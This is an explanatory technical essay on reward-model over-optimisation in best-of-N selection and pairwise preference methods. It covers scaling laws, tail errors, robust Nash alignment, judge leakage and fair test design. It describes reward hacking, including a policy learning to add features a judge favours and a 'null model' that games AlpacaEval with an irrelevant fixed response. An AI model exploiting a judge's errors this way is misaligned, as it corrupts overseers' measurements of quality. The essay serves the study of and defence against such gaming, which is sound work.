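Even if comparisons recorded how strongly each annotator felt, a judge trained on them would still misjudge some answers. These errors do little harm when a developer picks the better of two answers, but they matter more when the developer searches hundreds for the highest score, because the search also finds answers that the judge overrates. As selection gets stronger, the selected answer's score keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

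### How quality falls as selection gets stronger

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models. They then selected answers with a small model and checked the true score with the large one. For best-of-N, the true score followed

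gain = d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

Here α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model (this β isn't the KL penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using N up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. More training data raised the true scores and reduced over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

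Simple noise can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. True quality then rises, on average, by half as much as the score, so stronger selection still yields better answers. For quality to fall, the errors have to be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes how this happens when every answer is either correct or incorrect. With many samples, the winner comes from the extreme top of the score distribution, so the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common there. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and equally common incorrect answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer beats an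 incorrect one 67% of the time. But among answers that score above 5, incorrect ones are nearly 200 times as common, so the top-scoring answer in a large enough sample is almost always wrong.

How far a developer can safely push selection also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons, a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, then

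gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further selection has no more information to use. Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true gain. The limit assumes the best possible use of the data, so it explains why quality stops improving but not why it falls.

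### Whether dropping the scale helps

Rules that use only the order of the scores limit the damage from a few absurdly high ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers is nonsense that the reward model scores at 10, while ordinary answers score close to 0. KL-penalised training with β = 1 makes the nonsense about 22,000 times as likely relative to the other answers, so the policy returns it 69% of the time. A quantile reward can't exceed 1, however high the score. Training on the quantile reward with β = 0.1 makes the nonsense about 10 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, or only 0.1% of the output.

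This protection weakens as selection gets stronger, because the nonsense still ranks first. Best-of-N returns the nonsense whenever it is in the sample. A maximal lottery over all possible answers would return it every time if the pairwise judge preferred it to every other answer.

Best-of-N ignores the scale of the reward model's scores, so the curves that Gao and colleagues measured are evidence that a rule based on order can over-optimise. *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains why. Let g(u) be the average true quality of the answers at quantile u of the reward model's ranking. The average true quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is the integral of g(u) · N · u^(N−1) from 0 to 1, which depends on the reward model only through its ranking.

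Suppose the judge ranks 99% of answers correctly, with g(u) = u for these, but the top 1% of its ranking is nonsense worth 0.

| N | Average true quality | Chance of returning nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.08 | 92% |

Quality peaks at N = 9 or 10 and then collapses.

Replacing the reward model with a pairwise judge helps only if the judge makes fewer such errors. It may make more, because Tripathi and colleagues found pairwise verdicts easier to flip than separate scores. They also warn that a model in training can learn to add whatever irrelevant features the judge favours.

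A pairwise model may also need more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares two ways of estimating preferences among answers when a single score per answer explains them. One method estimates every pair separately, and the other pools all comparisons involving an answer into one score. With 16 answers and 100 labels per pair, the paper's formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within 0.21 of the true value for separate pairs and within 0.09 for scores. This example favours scores because it assumes that they fit, which they can't when preferences form a cycle. A neural pairwise model also shares information between pairs, unlike the method that estimates each pair separately.

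### Best-of-N judged by win rate

Whether best-of-N is a good method depends partly on how a developer measures success. Huang and colleagues earlier found it suboptimal for expected reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it more favourably by measuring the win rate against the reference policy.

They assume that a true reward ranks all the answers, and they describe the problem with two quantities. The pairwise error, ε, is the chance that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two answers from the reference policy is better. It depends only on the order of the answers, while the squared error in the earlier work changes if the developer rescales the scores. The coverage gap, I(M), measures how far the reference policy is from a better target policy. It is the amount of the target's probability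 that remains out of reach if no answer can become more than M times as likely as under the reference policy.

Up to a constant factor, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

N · ε · ln(1/ε) + I(N / ln(1/ε))

The gap term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include the good answers. The error term grows with N, because best-of-N can make a misjudged answer up to N times as likely. The paper also proves that in the worst case no method that samples answers and scores them can do better than the smallest value of M · ε + I(M). With the right N, best-of-N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

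It still over-optimises when N is too large. Their remedy is to draw N answers and return one at random from the best N/M, which is the top-fraction rule with q = 1/M. The bound becomes

I(M) + M · ε + 1/N

so drawing more samples no longer makes it worse. In the example with 1% nonsense, choosing at random from the top tenth gives an average quality of 0.85 with a large sample, slightly above the best that best-of-N can do. The developer still has to choose M, and too large a value brings the nonsense back.

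The change of measure matters because rare answers barely affect win rate, however valuable or disastrous they are. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 1,000, the rest are worth between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks the valuable one last. Best-of-99 then wins about 99% of comparisons with the reference policy, and a policy that always gives the valuable answer wins nearly 100%. The two differ by about one percentage point in win rate but by about 999 in expected reward. So the two conclusions about best-of-N don't conflict, but a developer who cares about rare, extreme outcomes can't rely on the favourable one.

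The theorem also gives little guidance on how large N should be in a real system. Formenti and colleagues trained preference models that were wrong on 24% of held-out pairs. At that error rate, N · ε is close to 1 when N = 4, so the bound guarantees nothing. Real judges can do much better than the bound suggests, because their errors needn't be concentrated at the top of the ranking. The theorem also assumes one true ranking, which rules out cases like the split example.

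### Coverage

Coverage is how often the reference policy produces the answers a better policy would give. If the reference policy gives a good answer once in 50 attempts, a policy that always gives a good answer makes those answers 50 times as likely. With M = 10, the coverage gap is 80%, and it falls to zero only at M = 50.

The judge therefore has to be more accurate when coverage is poor. To close the gap, the developer needs an M of about 50, so M · ε stays small only if the judge is wrong on far fewer than one pair in 50. If good answers appeared in half of all attempts, M = 2 would be enough, and the judge could make 25 times as many errors without changing the bound.

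Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid this problem, since the bound that Hosseini and colleagues prove for Best-of-Nash also depends on coverage. Improving the reference policy, for example by training it on good answers, helps both kinds of method because they then need less selection.

### Searching for the judge's errors

A developer can also guard against errors by marking down answers that the judge is unsure about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses this strategy, called pessimism, for best-of-N. If true quality follows a bell curve, choosing the best of N samples with a perfect judge raises quality by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations on average. The average gain is about 2.5 standard deviations with 100 samples and 3.2 with 1,000, so a cautious developer gives up little by choosing from fewer samples.

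Formenti and colleagues use uncertainty to find comparisons that people should label. They trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, with labels from a language model, and measured how much the five disagreed. Their average prediction was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of held-out comparisons where the models disagreed least, and 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most.

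They then trained two language models to play a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader writes an answer, and the Follower reads it and writes an alternative. Training rewards the Follower when the five preference models disagree about the pair, and the Leader when they agree. The table compares these policies with the untrained ones on new prompts. A comparison is flagged if the preference models' disagreement about it would rank in the top tenth of comparisons from the untrained policies.

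| Share of comparisons | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Flagged and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |

The game more than doubled the number of flagged errors per generated comparison. But annotators' time usually costs more than generating text, so the number of errors per label matters more. About 30% of the trained policies' flagged comparisons were wrong, while the figures for the untrained policies imply roughly 44%. A developer might therefore do better by generating more comparisons with the untrained policies and labelling the flagged ones. The trained policies' errors could still be more useful if they are of a different kind, but Formenti and colleagues haven't yet retrained the preference models on them. The experiments used small models and no human labels.

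### Planning for errors in the preference probabilities

Small errors in preference probabilities can change an equilibrium policy completely. In the cycle example, 55% of annotators prefer C to A, and the maximal lottery returns C 57% of the time. If the true share preferring C to A were 49%, A would beat both other answers and the maximal lottery would always return A. The original lottery would then win only 46.6% of its comparisons with A.

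Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) present a method that allows for such errors in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. It considers every table of preference probabilities within a chosen distance, ρ, of the estimate, and looks for the policy that does best against the worst table and the strongest opponent. Suppose the developer knows only that C beats A in between 49% and 61% of comparisons. Without the KL penalty, the robust lottery is 24% A, 7% B and 69% C. It wins at least 48.0% of comparisons against any opponent, wherever the true figure lies in that range.

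Ahmed and colleagues first tested the method on 60 small games with three answers each, in which one majority in a cycle was very narrow. When the errors were as large as the training had allowed for, the robust policy had a better worst case than the ordinary equilibrium method on all 60. The improvement was 0.016 with ρ = 0.1 and 0.049 with ρ = 0.4. But when the training allowed for much larger errors than the test contained (ρ = 0.4 versus 0.05), the robust policy did worse on every game.

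In a second test, three simulated groups of annotators judged continuations of film reviews. The researchers varied the sizes of the groups, and the robust policy matched or beat the ordinary one under 77% to 99% of the mixtures. These percentages don't measure how large its advantage was, since a mixture where it won 50.1% of comparisons counts the same as one where it won 90%.

The last test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to summarise Reddit posts. Three language models not used in training compared its summaries with those of a Nash-MD policy on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the robust policy's win rates in percent.

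| ρ in training | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |

Five of the six win rates are clearly above 50%, and outside judges make them more credible than most such results. It's less clear that robustness produced them, because the robust version also replaces Nash-MD's opponent with one it trains separately, and that change alone could affect the result. Ahmed and colleagues state that none of the experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee, and they don't compare the method with a reward model.

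### When the judge is related to the model

Many reported gains are hard to interpret because related models generate the training data and judge the result. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines three such relationships: the generator and judge are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. In each case, judges favoured models trained on data from their relatives. Tsai and colleagues report an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generates the data and judges, and about 3% to 9% when the two models share a family.

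One preference method often beats another by only a few points, and leakage could explain a gain that small. Leakage affects a comparison most when only one of the methods learned from a model related to the judge. If both learned from the same labels, some of the bias cancels out, but a method that follows those labels more closely may still pick up more of the judge's preferences. The Direct Nash Optimization runs have this problem because GPT-4o was both teacher and judge.

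An unrelated judge can also be unreliable. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of a reward model against a pairwise rule would train the reward model and a pairwise model from the same base model on the same labeled comparisons, then have both choose from the same sampled answers. To separate the effect of judging in pairs from the effect of the selection rule, researchers could use the pairwise model once to pick the answer with the highest average win rate and once to compute a maximal lottery. The gain comes from judging in pairs if the average win rate already beats the reward model, and from the rule if only the lottery does.

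The two methods should also use the same amount of computation for judging. In a round robin among 64 answers, the judge reads each answer 63 times. With about as much reading, 63 reward models could score all 64 answers, so a full round robin should be compared with a large ensemble of reward models. The researchers should repeat the test with sample sizes from about 4 to several hundred, because a method that is ahead at 4 may over-optimise and fall behind at 256.

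People who didn't label the training data should judge the results, without knowing which method chose which answer. Detecting a 55–45 preference with 80% power takes about 800 independent judgements, and a 52–48 preference takes about 4,900. The judges should also mark serious errors separately, because a win rate hardly changes when one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. They would need to check about 3,000 answers from each method to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that rare.
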